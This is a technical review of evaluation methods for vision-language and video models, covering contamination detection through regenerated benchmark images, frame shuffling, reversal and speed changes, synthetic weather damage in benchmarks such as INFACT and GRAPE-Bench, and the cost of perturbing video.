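Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, regenerate each benchmark image so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, a speed-limit sign changes from 35 to 45 while the road around it stays much the same. The procedure has five steps:

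1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o sees the image, the question, the old answer and the new one, and writes a detailed description of a picture in which the new answer is right.
3. Flux, an image generator, draws a picture from that description. An add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the outlines of the original, which preserves the layout.
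4. People discard every picture that doesn't have one clear answer.
5. The tested model answers the original and the new version of each remaining question. If its accuracy is lower on the new set, the method flags it as contaminated.

To check the method on models they knew were contaminated, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on the questions and answers of two benchmarks, RealWorldQA and MMStar, for one to three passes through the data. The next table gives results on 440 RealWorldQA questions for models trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

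| Model | Passes through the test data | Original images | New images | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 52.0% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 62.7% | 51.4% | −11.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 79.5% | 44.8% | −34.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 79.3% | 65.0% | −14.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 88.9% | 61.6% | −27.3 |

On both benchmarks, the method flagged every contaminated model and neither clean model. It also worked when the researchers reworded the questions before training, a case in which searching for copied text fails. After three training passes on reworded questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 59.1% on the original images and 38.9% on the new ones.

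The evidence is weaker for the most realistic case, in which a benchmark is a tiny part of a large training set. The researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other examples and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on them for one pass. The model then scored 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the new ones, a difference of eight questions, which could easily be chance. Its score on the original images was no higher than the clean model's, so there was little memorisation to detect.

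### Errors in the new answer key

The new answer is correct only if the generator drew what the description asked for. Image generators often fail at text and complicated shapes, and human reviewers kept 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA images and about a third of the 1,500 from MMStar. They judged only whether the question had one clear answer, not how good the picture looked.

OpenAI's o3 model can do this filtering for less than two dollars per thousand images, but its choices differed considerably from people's. It kept 294 of the 765 images, including 41 that people had rejected, and rejected 187 that people had kept. The two made the same decision on only 70% of images, when chance alone would give about 48%, though Park and colleagues call this high agreement. The contaminated models still did worse on the new images when o3 chose them, but for Qwen2-VL-7B after one LoRA pass the drop shrank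 from 14.3 points to 2.4.

A few bad items can reverse the verdict on a clean model. Qwen2-VL-7B's gain of 0.9 points amounts to four questions out of 440. If the generator had failed to change the sign in five more pictures, and the model had correctly read "35" from each, the new key would have marked those five answers wrong. The gain would have become a loss, and the method would have flagged the model.

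An edit can succeed and still leave the old answer defensible. If the sign is changed from 35 to 45 but "35" is also painted on the road, both answers have support. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instructs the language model that scores the answers to allow an unchanged answer if enough unedited evidence still supports it.

Preventing such items takes less work than finding them later. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which uses edited images for training, has a model choose an option that a single local edit can make true. The edit must also make the old answer clearly false, and the instructions rule out details too small to see. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images, at a total cost of about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per finished image. A finished edit may still be wrong, so these rules reduce the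 need for checking but don't remove it.

Drawing both images with a program avoids the problem almost entirely, because the code specifies what each image contains. Three quarters of the *VisualFLIP* pairs were made this way. Zhu and colleagues relied on manual inspection for the rest, and acknowledge that they ran no separate study with annotators.

### Harder images or memorised answers

Park and colleagues argue that greater difficulty doesn't explain a model's lower score on the new images, because clean models do better on them. Besides the two in the table, GPT-4o gained about 4 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash about 3, Phi-3.5-Vision about 16, and InternVL2.5-8B less than 1. The generator often makes the decisive detail more prominent, for instance by enlarging a distant traffic sign until it is easy to read.

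This result depends on constructing the new images carefully. In an earlier version, GPT-4o wrote the image descriptions from only the question and the new answer, and many of the resulting images lacked something the question needed. Clean models therefore did much worse on the new images than on the originals, and the detection rule would have flagged them.

The argument is also partly circular. The rule's main attraction is that it needs no clean model for comparison, but the evidence that the new images are no harder comes from models the researchers trust to be clean. They acknowledge that this is an assumption for GPT-4o and the other three models in that group.

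Images that are too easy cause the opposite problem. On MMStar, the clean LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 37.8% on the original images to 69.3% on the new ones. When the new images are that much easier, a model could have memorised a fair number of answers and still improve. That didn't happen in the experiments. The contaminated versions scored only 33% to 44% on the new images, far below the clean model.

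Memorisation would explain that fall if the contaminated models were repeating the old answers. But intensive training on a small set of questions can also damage a model's general ability. Counting how often the wrong answers match the old correct option would help distinguish the two explanations, as would training a model for just as long on unrelated questions.

Real photographs provide the best evidence that artificial images don't cause the gap. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on one photograph from each NaturalBench pair and tested it on the other. The clean model scored almost the same on both halves, 65.6% and 65.9%. After one LoRA pass, it scored 81.5% on the photographs it had trained on and 61.4% on the others. The gap reached 46 points under the heaviest training.

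The rule did less well on descriptions in the model's own words, which GPT-4o graded. The clean model scored 4.7 points higher on the changed images than on the originals. Three of the four models with a single pass of contamination also scored higher on the changed images, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, so the rule missed their contamination. Comparing them with the clean model would have raised suspicion, because their gains were smaller, but someone who tests a commercial model rarely has a clean version for comparison.

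## Corrupted and reordered video

The correct answer to a question about a video can depend on what a single frame shows, on what all the frames show together, or on their order and speed. Suppose a 20-second clip shows a red bus that waits at a stop for six seconds while a passenger gets off, and a cyclist who is in view for one second. The next table gives the correct answers to four questions about the clip after four edits.

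| Question (original answer) | One second missing | Frames shuffled | Frames reversed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? (red) | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Does a cyclist ride past? (yes) | Unclear if the cyclist's second is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the passenger get on or off? (off) | Usually off | Unclear | On | Off |
| Does the bus wait more than ten seconds? (no) | No | No | No | Yes |

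Shuffling preserves the meaning for the colour question but not for the passenger question. Some benchmarks still treat shuffling as harmless for all their questions.

### From damaged frames to damaged motion

*Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) tested models that find a video from its caption, altering both the videos and the captions. It applied 18 kinds of visual change, each at five strengths, to two collections. MSRVTT-P contains clips of about ten seconds, and YouCook2-P contains cooking videos several minutes long, with each caption tied to a stretch of the video. Thirteen of the changes affect the picture through noise, blur, camera movement or compression. The other five affect the timing or order of frames: slower playback, slower playback in reverse, freezing, shuffling frames within a segment, and shuffling whole segments.

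The main score is a model's retrieval rate on altered videos divided by its rate on the originals, so 1 means no loss. On MSRVTT-P, nine combinations of model and training averaged between 0.88 and 1.03 for temporal changes, but between 0.22 and 0.81 for noise. The researchers concluded that the models rely on objects and scenes more than on motion. One of the models receives only four frames per clip, so it has little motion to use.

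Shuffling whole segments of the cooking videos lowered the performance of every model tested. The researchers call this poor robustness but "good model behavior", because the captions no longer match what the video shows at that point.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, criticise the 2022 corruptions as mainly "frame-wise extensions of image artifacts". This criticism overlooks the five changes to time but is right about the noise, blur and camera changes, which alter each frame separately. If noise of standard deviation σ is independent in each of *n* frames, averaging the frames of a motionless scene reduces the standard deviation to σ/√*n*, which is a quarter of σ for 16 frames. A dirty lens leaves the same marks in every frame, so averaging doesn't remove them.

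Their own benchmark uses the same noise pattern throughout a video and blurs fast-moving regions more heavily. It also tracks the main object and covers it. Covering the object is a demanding test of whether a model can find the right caption from the remaining clues, but it would make many questions about that object unanswerable.

### One edit, two opposite scores

*Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Trust-videoLLMs, a benchmark that treats missing and misordered frames as damage a good model should withstand. The researchers took 200 videos from MVBench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about short videos, and dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2 while "maintaining the core content". It isn't clear whether this probability applies to each frame or each video.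 If it applies to each video, only about 40 of the 200 videos changed, and even a model that depended heavily on frame order might score only slightly lower.

Several models lost almost no accuracy, with drops of 0.0 points for Google's Gemini 1.5 models, 0.2 for Video-ChatGPT and 0.8 for VideoLLaMA3. The Oryx models gained 1.65 points and ShareGPT4Video gained 3.2, or about six questions out of 200. Anthropic's Claude models lost more, and the researchers suggest that these models may rely more on precise timing. If so, their benchmark scores fall because they use information that the question may require.

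The rankings show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked first of 23 models in both of the benchmark's categories for understanding clean videos, but 21st for robustness to changes in time. Video-ChatGPT ranked last in both categories but fifth for robustness. On another sample of 100 MVBench videos, it answered only 1% of questions correctly, so its accuracy could hardly fall any further.

In *INFACT*, by contrast, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) expect shuffling or reversing a video to change the model's answer. They use questions whose answers depend on order, some of them also from MVBench, and count an unchanged answer as a failure. ShareGPT4Video, which Trust-videoLLMs ranks second for robustness to changes in time, kept about 90% of its correct answers to questions about what happens in the video and all of its correct answers to questions about whether a procedure is in the right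 order. INFACT gives it one of the lowest scores on both kinds of question.

### What a near-zero drop can mean

A model that loses no accuracy when video frames are shuffled may be usefully robust. For example, a model that understands baking can infer that frames showing batter come before frames showing the finished cake. But the model may also ignore order and answer from what usually happens, or the question may need only one frame. Accuracy is unchanged in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

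*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes a control that separates some of them. The evaluator asks each question with blank frames, with one frame repeated, with the full video and with shuffled frames. Two differences then matter:

- The multiframe gain is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on the single frame.
- The order gain is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on the shuffled frames.

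Suppose a model scores 60% on the full video and 58% on shuffled frames. If it also scores 57% on a single frame, it gets little from the other frames, and the small drop from shuffling is almost no evidence of how it handles order. If it instead scores 35% on a single frame, it needs several frames but hardly uses their order. The evaluator also has to decide whether shuffled frames keep their original timestamps, which many models receive as text before each frame. If they do, the model can use them to recover the original order.

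*Video-HOCA* (2026) compared the effects of removing and shuffling frames in videos of physically impossible events. For Qwen3.5-122B, replacing the 16 frames with the middle one reduced accuracy on all the reasoning tasks. Shuffling them clearly reduced accuracy on only one task, so the model relied more on having frames from many moments than on their order.

That result still doesn't show whether the questions need order. One way to find out is to look for people or models that fail without it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling barely affected VLMs on videos of facial expressions. Qwen2.5-VL even improved slightly on one dataset, from 0.245 to 0.251 on a scale of 0 to 1. Specialised models without a language component did far worse on the same shuffled videos. This suggests that order carries useful information that the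 VLMs don't use. But the specialised models were trained on ordered video, so the unfamiliarity of shuffled frames may also have hurt their performance.

Differences between benchmarks suggest that the questions partly explain the results. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested the same three models on eight benchmarks and found that changing the frame order affected scores on some, such as TVBench, but hardly affected them on VITATECS. Test designers can also rule out shortcuts in advance. On *TimeBlind* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 52.2% of individual questions correctly from a single frame and 49.6% from shuffled frames, both around chance.

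Dropping frames and shuffling them also need separate scores, which Trust-videoLLMs doesn't report. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests questions about brief events. Shuffling lowered three models' scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points, while removing the frames showing the decisive event lowered them by 7.7 to 15.0. When the frames were shuffled, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on counting questions but rose from 28.9% to 29.6% on questions about whether an event was visible.

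A larger drop in score when frames are reordered can mean that a model has improved. *ORDO* (2026) trains models on tasks that depend on order and tests them on TOMATO, a benchmark of motion and timing. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the untrained models' scores by about 9 points and the trained models' scores by 24 to 30. With the frames out of order, the trained models scored within 2.3 points of the untrained ones, so they had lost mainly what the training had added. A robustness score based on the drop would rank the trained models far below the untrained ones, even though the trained models do better on video in the correct order.

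Reversing a video can give stronger evidence than shuffling it because reversal often changes the correct answer in a predictable way. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) trains models to judge whether a description gives events in the right order. Shuffling moved the trained judges' AUROC for order towards chance, and reversal pushed it below chance. A judge that ignored order would not be expected to start preferring descriptions that were wrong for the original video.

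### INFACT's four modes

INFACT has 9,800 questions about real and generated videos. Its "faithfulness" questions ask what a video shows, and its "factuality" questions also need outside knowledge, such as the correct order of steps in a repair. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with 16 frames per video in four modes:

- The base mode uses the original video.
- Visual degradation adds noise, motion blur or heavy compression.
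- Evidence corruption adds false or irrelevant captions, faulty subtitles, or pixel changes designed to mislead image encoders.
- Temporal intervention shuffles or reverses the frames, but only for questions whose answers depend on order.

The resist rate, used for the second and third modes, is the share of originally correct answers that remain correct. The temporal sensitivity score, used for the fourth, is the share of originally correct answers that change. The next table gives both metrics for six models. All columns except the last cover faithfulness questions.

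| Model | Base accuracy | Resist rate: degradation | Resist rate: corruption | Temporal sensitivity | Temporal sensitivity: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% | 89.8% | 92.1% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 78.6% | 77.7% | 20.7% | 33.7% |
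| PLLaVA-13B | 45.8% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues write that misleading evidence does more harm than poor picture quality. This was true for 13 of the 14 models on factuality questions, with the other tied, but for only six on faithfulness questions. Captions caused most of the harm, and faulty subtitles caused little. Yang and colleagues also warn in the abstract that accuracy on clean videos doesn't reliably carry over to the other modes. However, the correlation between base accuracy and average reliability across the 14 models was 0.978, so the more accurate models were usually more reliable, though models of similar accuracy can still differ.

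A good check of the videos supports the resist rates. For each kind of damage, three people who hadn't seen the answer key reviewed 200 altered items. They judged at least 98.5% answerable, and their majority answer matched the key in at least 99.5% of those. The figures for misleading captions were slightly lower, at 94.0% and 94.5% respectively. The loss of correct answers under blur, noise and compression is therefore mostly due to model errors.

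Nobody ran the same check on shuffling and reversal, where the assumption that the answer must change is weaker. An example question in INFACT is about which way a wheel turns, with "counter-clockwise then clockwise" as an option. Reversing such a video swaps both the order of the two movements and their directions, so the wheel still turns counter-clockwise first. Reversal also doesn't change how many times an action is repeated. In these cases, a model that correctly gave the same answer for the original and reversed videos would lose points.

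The factuality questions have a related problem. The order-sensitive ones ask whether the steps of a procedure are in a logical order, and the dataset's builders made the wrong sequences by shuffling correct ones. If a video already shows the wrong order, shuffling it will nearly always leave the answer at "no". Only the videos with a correct sequence offer a clear test, because their answer should change from "yes" to "no".

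Eight of the 14 models scored zero on these questions under both shuffling and reversal. Yang and colleagues call this temporal inertia. A simpler possibility is that these models give the same verdict on every procedure. A model that always answers "yes" would be right about the correct sequences and would still answer "yes" after the frames were shuffled or reversed. Comparing a model's answers on correct and incorrect originals would show whether it does this.

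Even an ideal model might not reach 100%, because when shuffling makes a four-option question unanswerable, a model that has to choose will pick the old answer about a quarter of the time. A high score can also come from instability, since any new answer counts as a success, even a wrong one.

To check for instability, Yang and colleagues compared seven models on questions that depend on order and questions that don't. Shuffling and reversal changed 14.0% to 28.0% of correct answers in the first group and 4.5% to 9.0% in the second, so most of the effect was specific to order. INFACT also tests the questions without video, where models scored 26% to 31%. It has no single-frame test, so a low temporal sensitivity score may still mean that one frame is enough to answer the question.

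### GRAPE-Bench and bad weather

The most recent large test, *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies 12 kinds of synthetic damage to video frames without changing their order. Driving videos are altered to show rain, snow, fog or night. Everyday videos are given the effects of a wet lens, obscured glass, two kinds of bad exposure, two kinds of blur, heavy compression or transmission errors. The benchmark has 10,841 video samples with three questions each, plus a separate set of 572 real driving videos with 1,716 questions. Nearly all the real videos were filmed in rain, snow or fog or at night.

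The damage is more realistic for video than noise added to each frame separately. Raindrops and snowflakes follow continuous paths, droplets on the lens stay in place, and motion blur combines neighbouring frames. For transmission errors, a program corrupts the encoded file then decodes it, so the faults spread as they would in a broken stream. But each kind of damage has only one strength, so the benchmark can't show how strong the damage must be before a model's answer changes or the question becomes unanswerable.

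The three questions about each video require progressively more reasoning. The first level is about something obvious, such as whether a car stopped for a red light. The second is about a detail or movement, and the third requires combining several observations. Most models had to return only a letter, and the benchmark doesn't score their chains of thought.

An automatic process checks the synthetic questions for faulty options, unclear wording, repetition, answers that the frames don't support, questions that a model can answer without the video, and implausible wrong options. All but 23 of the 10,841 groups of questions passed, and people revised the 23 that failed. However, the check for visual support uses frames from the original video, and He and colleagues describe no check that people can still answer the questions after the video is damaged. The process also doesn't rule out questions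 that need only one frame.

All 23 open models lost accuracy on the damaged videos. The losses ranged from 7.8 points for Qwen3.6-27B, which still scored 80.3%, to 11.4 for VideoLLaMA3, which scored 60.9%. The next table gives the average loss in points for each kind of damage.

| Damage | All questions | First level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured glass | 20.1 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Defocus | 14.1 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
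| Heavy compression | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Wet lens | 10.6 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Underexposure | 9.6 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Snow | 9.5 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Rain | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Motion blur | 7.1 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Night | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Overexposure | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Transmission errors | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The ranking of the kinds of damage is specific to these settings, because each kind was applied to its own set of videos and at its own strength. Obscured glass hurt all 23 models most, which He and colleagues take as a sign that it is consistently difficult. As with still images, the result would be the same if the damage hid the evidence needed to answer the questions.

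The strongest model under obscured glass still answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. If a share *u* of the questions were unanswerable and the model guessed among four options on those, its accuracy could be at most 1 − 0.75*u*, so *u* is at most about 34%. Erased evidence could therefore explain the whole average loss of 20 points, though this bound doesn't show that it does.

The larger losses on first-level questions are surprising, since these should be the easiest. He and colleagues point out that models start from lower accuracy at the third level, so their accuracy has less room to fall. Glass may also hide the single object that a simple question asks about, while a third-level question leaves more clues for guessing the answer.

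### Real footage and training on damaged video

The questions about the real driving videos are more reliably answerable because annotators wrote or revised them while watching the degraded footage and discarded unsuitable clips. Among the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.4%, and Kimi K3, the best open model, scored 85.4%. There is no clear-weather version of the same scenes, so these scores don't show how much the weather reduced accuracy.

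A model with a higher overall score can still do worse on simple questions. Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 2.2 points overall but scored lower on first-level questions, 86.7% to 89.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, which He and colleagues used to rate each question's importance for safety, gave first-level questions the highest average rating.

Some rankings reversed between synthetic and real weather. Gemma 4 31B beat Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four synthetic conditions, then trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real ones. Unrealistic synthetic rain and snow could contribute to the reversal, but so could differences in the scenes and questions. The published losses imply that Gemma already led by 2 to 4 points on the uncorrupted versions of the synthetic set's driving videos, so at least part of the reversal does not come from how the weather was simulated.

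Training on the synthetic videos helped with real ones. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the real set rose from 76.7% to 81.1% after it learned to give the correct letter for damaged videos. Training it to write short explanations before answering raised accuracy only to 78.1%. Adding guidance from a copy of the model that saw the undamaged video brought this to 80.4%.

The training runs also give a rough idea of how much evidence the damage left. After training, the model correctly answered up to 87.5% of 897 questions about damaged videos it hadn't seen, more than the 84% the untrained model scored on the full set of undamaged ones. By the same calculation as for glass, at most about 17% of those 897 questions could be unanswerable. But this assumes that the model guesses blindly when the evidence is gone, and training may have taught it patterns in the machine-written options. In one series of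 runs, longer training raised accuracy on the synthetic questions from 85.7% to 87.4%, while accuracy on real footage fell from 77.8% to 75.0%.

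## What it costs to perturb video

Testing a model on an altered image takes one more call with one more picture. An altered video can contain hundreds of pictures, and someone has to make, store and check the new clip before the model sees it. For *N* clips with *V* variants each and one question per clip, the total cost is

*C* = *N* [*V*(*g* + *s* + *h*) + (*V* + 1)*Ftp*].

The first part is the cost of the variants, where *g* is the cost of making one, *s* the cost of storing or re-encoding it, and *h* the cost of checking that the answer still holds. The second part is the cost of running the model, which receives *F* frames at *t* tokens each and a price of *p* per token. The extra 1 is for the original clip. Text, sound and the model's output add further costs.

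Suppose a model receives 64 frames per clip at 256 tokens each, or 16,384 visual tokens. Running 1,000 clips once uses about 16.4 million tokens. Running 16 variants of each clip uses another 262.1 million, for a total of about 278.5 million.

Each additional question about a video requires another round of model calls. GRAPE-Bench has three questions per video, and He and colleagues asked 23 models every question about both the clean and the damaged version. This produced about 1.5 million answers, even though each group of three questions shared a single damaged video.

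### Prices for a current model

Google's *Media resolution* guide lists a default of 70 tokens per video frame for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. It recommends high resolution, which uses 280 tokens per frame, for dense text and small details. At the default, a 64-frame clip takes 4,480 tokens, so 17 versions of each of 1,000 clips take about 76 million.

Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026, and twice that afterwards. At the current price, the whole test costs $57 at the default resolution or $228 at high resolution. On Gemini 4 Argon, which Google Cloud lists at $4 per million from December 2026, it costs $305 at the default resolution. If Gemini 3.8 Flash writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, its output adds $64, about as much as the video costs at the default resolution.

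The next table compares these charges with the other parts of the formula, assuming that each clip lasts 64 seconds, takes up 40 megabytes and needs one viewing by a person paid $20 an hour. The price of generated edits is based on Google's rate for its video editing model, Gemini Omni Flash, which is about $0.10 per second of finished video. It does not account for any limit on clip length.

| Part of the cost | Blur or noise | Generated edits |
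|---|---|---|
| Making 16,000 variants | Computer time only | About $102,000 |
| Storing them | 640 gigabytes | 640 gigabytes |
| Running Gemini 3.8 Flash | $57 | $57 |
| Watching each variant once | About $5,700 | About $5,700 |

For clips of this length, running the model costs the least of the priced items. Checking costs a hundred times as much, and generating the edits costs far more than checking. Longer videos narrow the gap only a little, because viewing time also grows with length.

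An evaluator can check a sample of the variants instead of all of them. If people review 200 variants of one kind and find none invalid, the true share of invalid items is probably below 1.5% (approximately 3 divided by the sample size). This limits how much invalid items can distort the flip rate, but it doesn't identify which of the unreviewed variants are invalid.

Re-encoding takes little compute but can bias the result. In one study, for instance, He and colleagues re-encoded the clips that had transmission errors. Each lossy encoding slightly degrades the picture, so a changed answer could come from the second encoding instead of the intended damage. Passing the original clip through the same encoder removes this difference.

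### What Ro-Bench's edited videos measure

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-Bench*, used the expensive kind of variant. Their benchmark edits the style, objects or background of a video from written instructions, and it has about 2,100 edited clips and 8,600 multiple-choice questions. The pipeline has five steps:

1. The researchers collect videos and captions from four public datasets and the internet.
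2. A language model splits each caption into the object's attributes, its action, the background and the style, then changes one or more of these.
3. A video editing model receives the original video and the new caption and produces an edited clip. The researchers compared several editing models on how well they handled fantastical content, complex scenes, camera motion and object motion, and kept the best three.
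4. People filter the clips by hand.
5. GPT-4o writes the questions, and a language model takes the correct answers from the captions.

The answer key therefore describes the requested edit, which may differ from what the clip shows, as with regenerated still images. Manual filtering should remove faulty clips, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many clips were rejected or how well people answered the final questions.

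They report no costs either. At Google's current price, 2,100 ten-second clips would cost about $2,100, and rejected clips would add to that. In the contamination test on still images, reviewers kept 440 of 765 RealWorldQA pictures. If they kept the same share of clips, 2,100 usable clips would take about 3,650 attempts.

All eight video models lost accuracy on the edited clips. The next table shows accuracy on original and edited videos for VideoChat2, which had the smallest overall drop, and LLaVA-Next, which had the largest, along with the average drop for all eight.

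| Task | VideoChat2 | LLaVA-Next | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recognition | 67.1% / 51.4% | 64.2% / 24.4% | 24.0 |
| Captioning | 74.3% / 62.6% | 68.1% / 40.0% | 18.8 |
| Object recognition | 68.3% / 57.1% | 69.0% / 48.7% | 15.9 |
| Object existence | 75.0% / 72.2% | 78.6% / 60.6% | 11.5 |
| All four | 71.2% / 60.8% | 70.0% / 43.4% | 17.6 |

VideoChat2 lost 10.34 points overall, and LLaVA-Next lost 26.56. Each figure is the difference between a model's accuracy against two answer keys, so it doesn't measure how often the model repeated its answer to the original clip.

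Weak models explain part of the loss. The three models with an unmodified CLIP image encoder lost 22.6 points on average, compared with 14.6 for the five with larger or specially trained encoders. But accuracy on the original videos doesn't predict the drop here, since VideoChat2 and LLaVA-Next were almost equally accurate on those videos and lost different amounts.

All eight are also small models by current standards, and nobody has published Ro-Bench results for the newest ones. Other tests suggest that newer models would still lose some accuracy. On GRAPE-Bench's damaged videos, the open models lost 8 to 11 points. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He and Boo, 2026) reports accuracy losses of up to 35% under simulated weather, obstructions and camera motion. However, those tests don't change the correct answer, so they measure something different from Ro-Bench.

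Unfamiliar content probably explains more of the drop in accuracy between original and edited clips. Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Next on 332 original videos, 1,328 edited ones and 6,640 questions. Its accuracy on edited clips rose from 43.4% to 74.2%, and the drop shrank from 26.56 points to 4.83. (The paper's "21.73% performance increase" is the difference between the two drops.) A second copy, trained only on unedited video, still lost about 29 points, so practice with the question format was not enough to reduce the drop.

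The trained model's accuracy also puts a rough limit on how much of the 24-point loss editing faults could explain. The model correctly answered 81.4% of the action questions about edited clips, so at most 18.6% of those questions could have had a wrong answer key. If the eight models had failed all of these, they would have lost about 12 points. If the edits had instead made questions unanswerable, the models would have lost at most about 10 points, assuming they guessed among four options.

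By this estimate, faulty edits could explain up to half of the largest drop. The estimate fails if the model learned to exploit the pipeline during training. The strange answer is often the right one in edited clips, so a model that can recognise generated video could learn to pick that answer. The paper also doesn't report whether the training and test clips came from different source videos.

On MVBench, which uses real video, the score of the model trained on edited clips rose from 31.6% to 44.3%, so it learned more than how to spot generated video. Yang and colleagues give no MVBench score for the copy trained on unedited video, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the edits.

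Performance dropped most on action questions, which the researchers attribute to disrupted motion cues that lead models to invent events. Editing software may also reproduce movement less accurately than appearance. Asking a few people the same questions about the same clips would distinguish between these explanations, at a small fraction of the cost of making the clips.

### Playback speed and other cheap changes

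*Uncertainty-o* changes playback speed, drops frames or applies image filters to each frame, instead of using generated edits. It also rewords the question, then measures the entropy of the answers. The next table gives its results for the 2023 model Video-LLaMA on MSRVTT-QA, a set of questions about short web videos.

| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, nothing altered | 0.516 |
| Question reworded | 0.530 |
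| Video altered | 0.541 |
| Both altered, matched strengths, five variants | 0.554 |
| The same with strengths paired at random | 0.511 |
| The same with two variants | 0.506 |
| The same with three variants | 0.542 |
| The same with ten variants | 0.549 |

Altering both inputs worked best, and it also beat repeated sampling on two other video datasets, by 0.053 and 0.083. But on MSRVTT-QA, even the best setting was close to chance. UMPIRE, which does not alter the inputs, reached 0.812 on Video-MME, though with a different model and different questions.

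The random pairing uses the same kinds of change in a different order, yet it scored below repeated sampling with no changes at all. The paper takes this as support for matching mild changes with mild ones, but it gives no margins of error, so the differences in the table may be mostly noise. The paper also suggests that ten variants do worse than five. That difference may be noise too, but these results give no reason to run the extra five.

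Changing the playback speed preserves the correct answer to many questions but changes it for others. In the 20-second clip of the bus stop, the bus waits six seconds. At *r* times the original speed, the wait on screen lasts 6/*r* seconds, so the answer to "How long does it take?" becomes 12 seconds at half speed and 7.5 seconds at a speed of 0.8. The answer to "Does the bus wait more than ten seconds?" changes from no to yes only at speeds below 0.6. Changing the speed can also affect whether a person appears to be walking or running.

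The effect on the model depends on how its software picks frames. In GRAPE-Bench, the target rate for the Qwen models was two frames per second, while InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 received 32 evenly spaced frames whatever the video's length. At half speed, Qwen would get 80 frames of the bus clip instead of 40, which would take about twice the compute. InternVL3.5 would still get 32 frames, from almost exactly the same moments. Unless its input includes timestamps, it could not detect the change, so a stable answer would not be evidence of robustness to speed.

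Slowing a clip can also add evidence. According to earlier Google documentation quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?*, the service took one frame per second, could lose the details of fast action, and gave better results if users slowed such clips down. The cyclist in the bus clip is in view for one second. At double speed, the cyclist is in view for only half a second, so sampling one frame per second would miss the cyclist about half the time. At half speed, two frames would show the cyclist. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", slowing the clip may have corrected an error.

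### Fewer variants and fewer altered frames

The simplest way to reduce computation is to make fewer variants. FESTA kept most of its accuracy with eight extra calls instead of 112, and *Uncertainty-o* got most of its gain from three variants. Both methods measure disagreement among answers. Using fewer variants does more harm to a robustness test meant to find rare failures. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the chance of exposing the instability falls from 56% with 16 variants to 19% with four. With few variants, an evaluator also can't test enough perturbation strengths to find where the answer first changes.

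GRAPE-Bench goes furthest, applying only one kind of damage to each question group. Applying all four kinds to each driving group and all eight to each everyday group would have taken 74,728 damaged versions instead of 10,841. The smaller design still estimates the average loss for each kind of damage, but it can't compare fog with rain on the same scene and question, or show how many questions would have changed under at least one kind.

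An evaluator can also alter only the frames the model will receive. A 64-second video at 30 frames per second has 1,920 frames, so changing 64 of them takes a thirtieth of the work. This works for blur, noise and brightness, but not for realistic motion blur or transmission errors, which also depend on the frames in between. The altered frames have to match each model's sampling rule, so a set prepared for one model may not fit another.

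Sending altered frames as separate images can take many more tokens than sending them as video. By default, Gemini 4 uses up to 1,120 tokens for an image but 70 for a video frame, so 64 frames could take 71,680 tokens as images instead of 4,480 as video. Joining the frames into a short video avoids this increase. Changing the start point, end point or frame rate doesn't require a new file, because Google's *Class VideoMetadata* includes these among the settings sent with a video.

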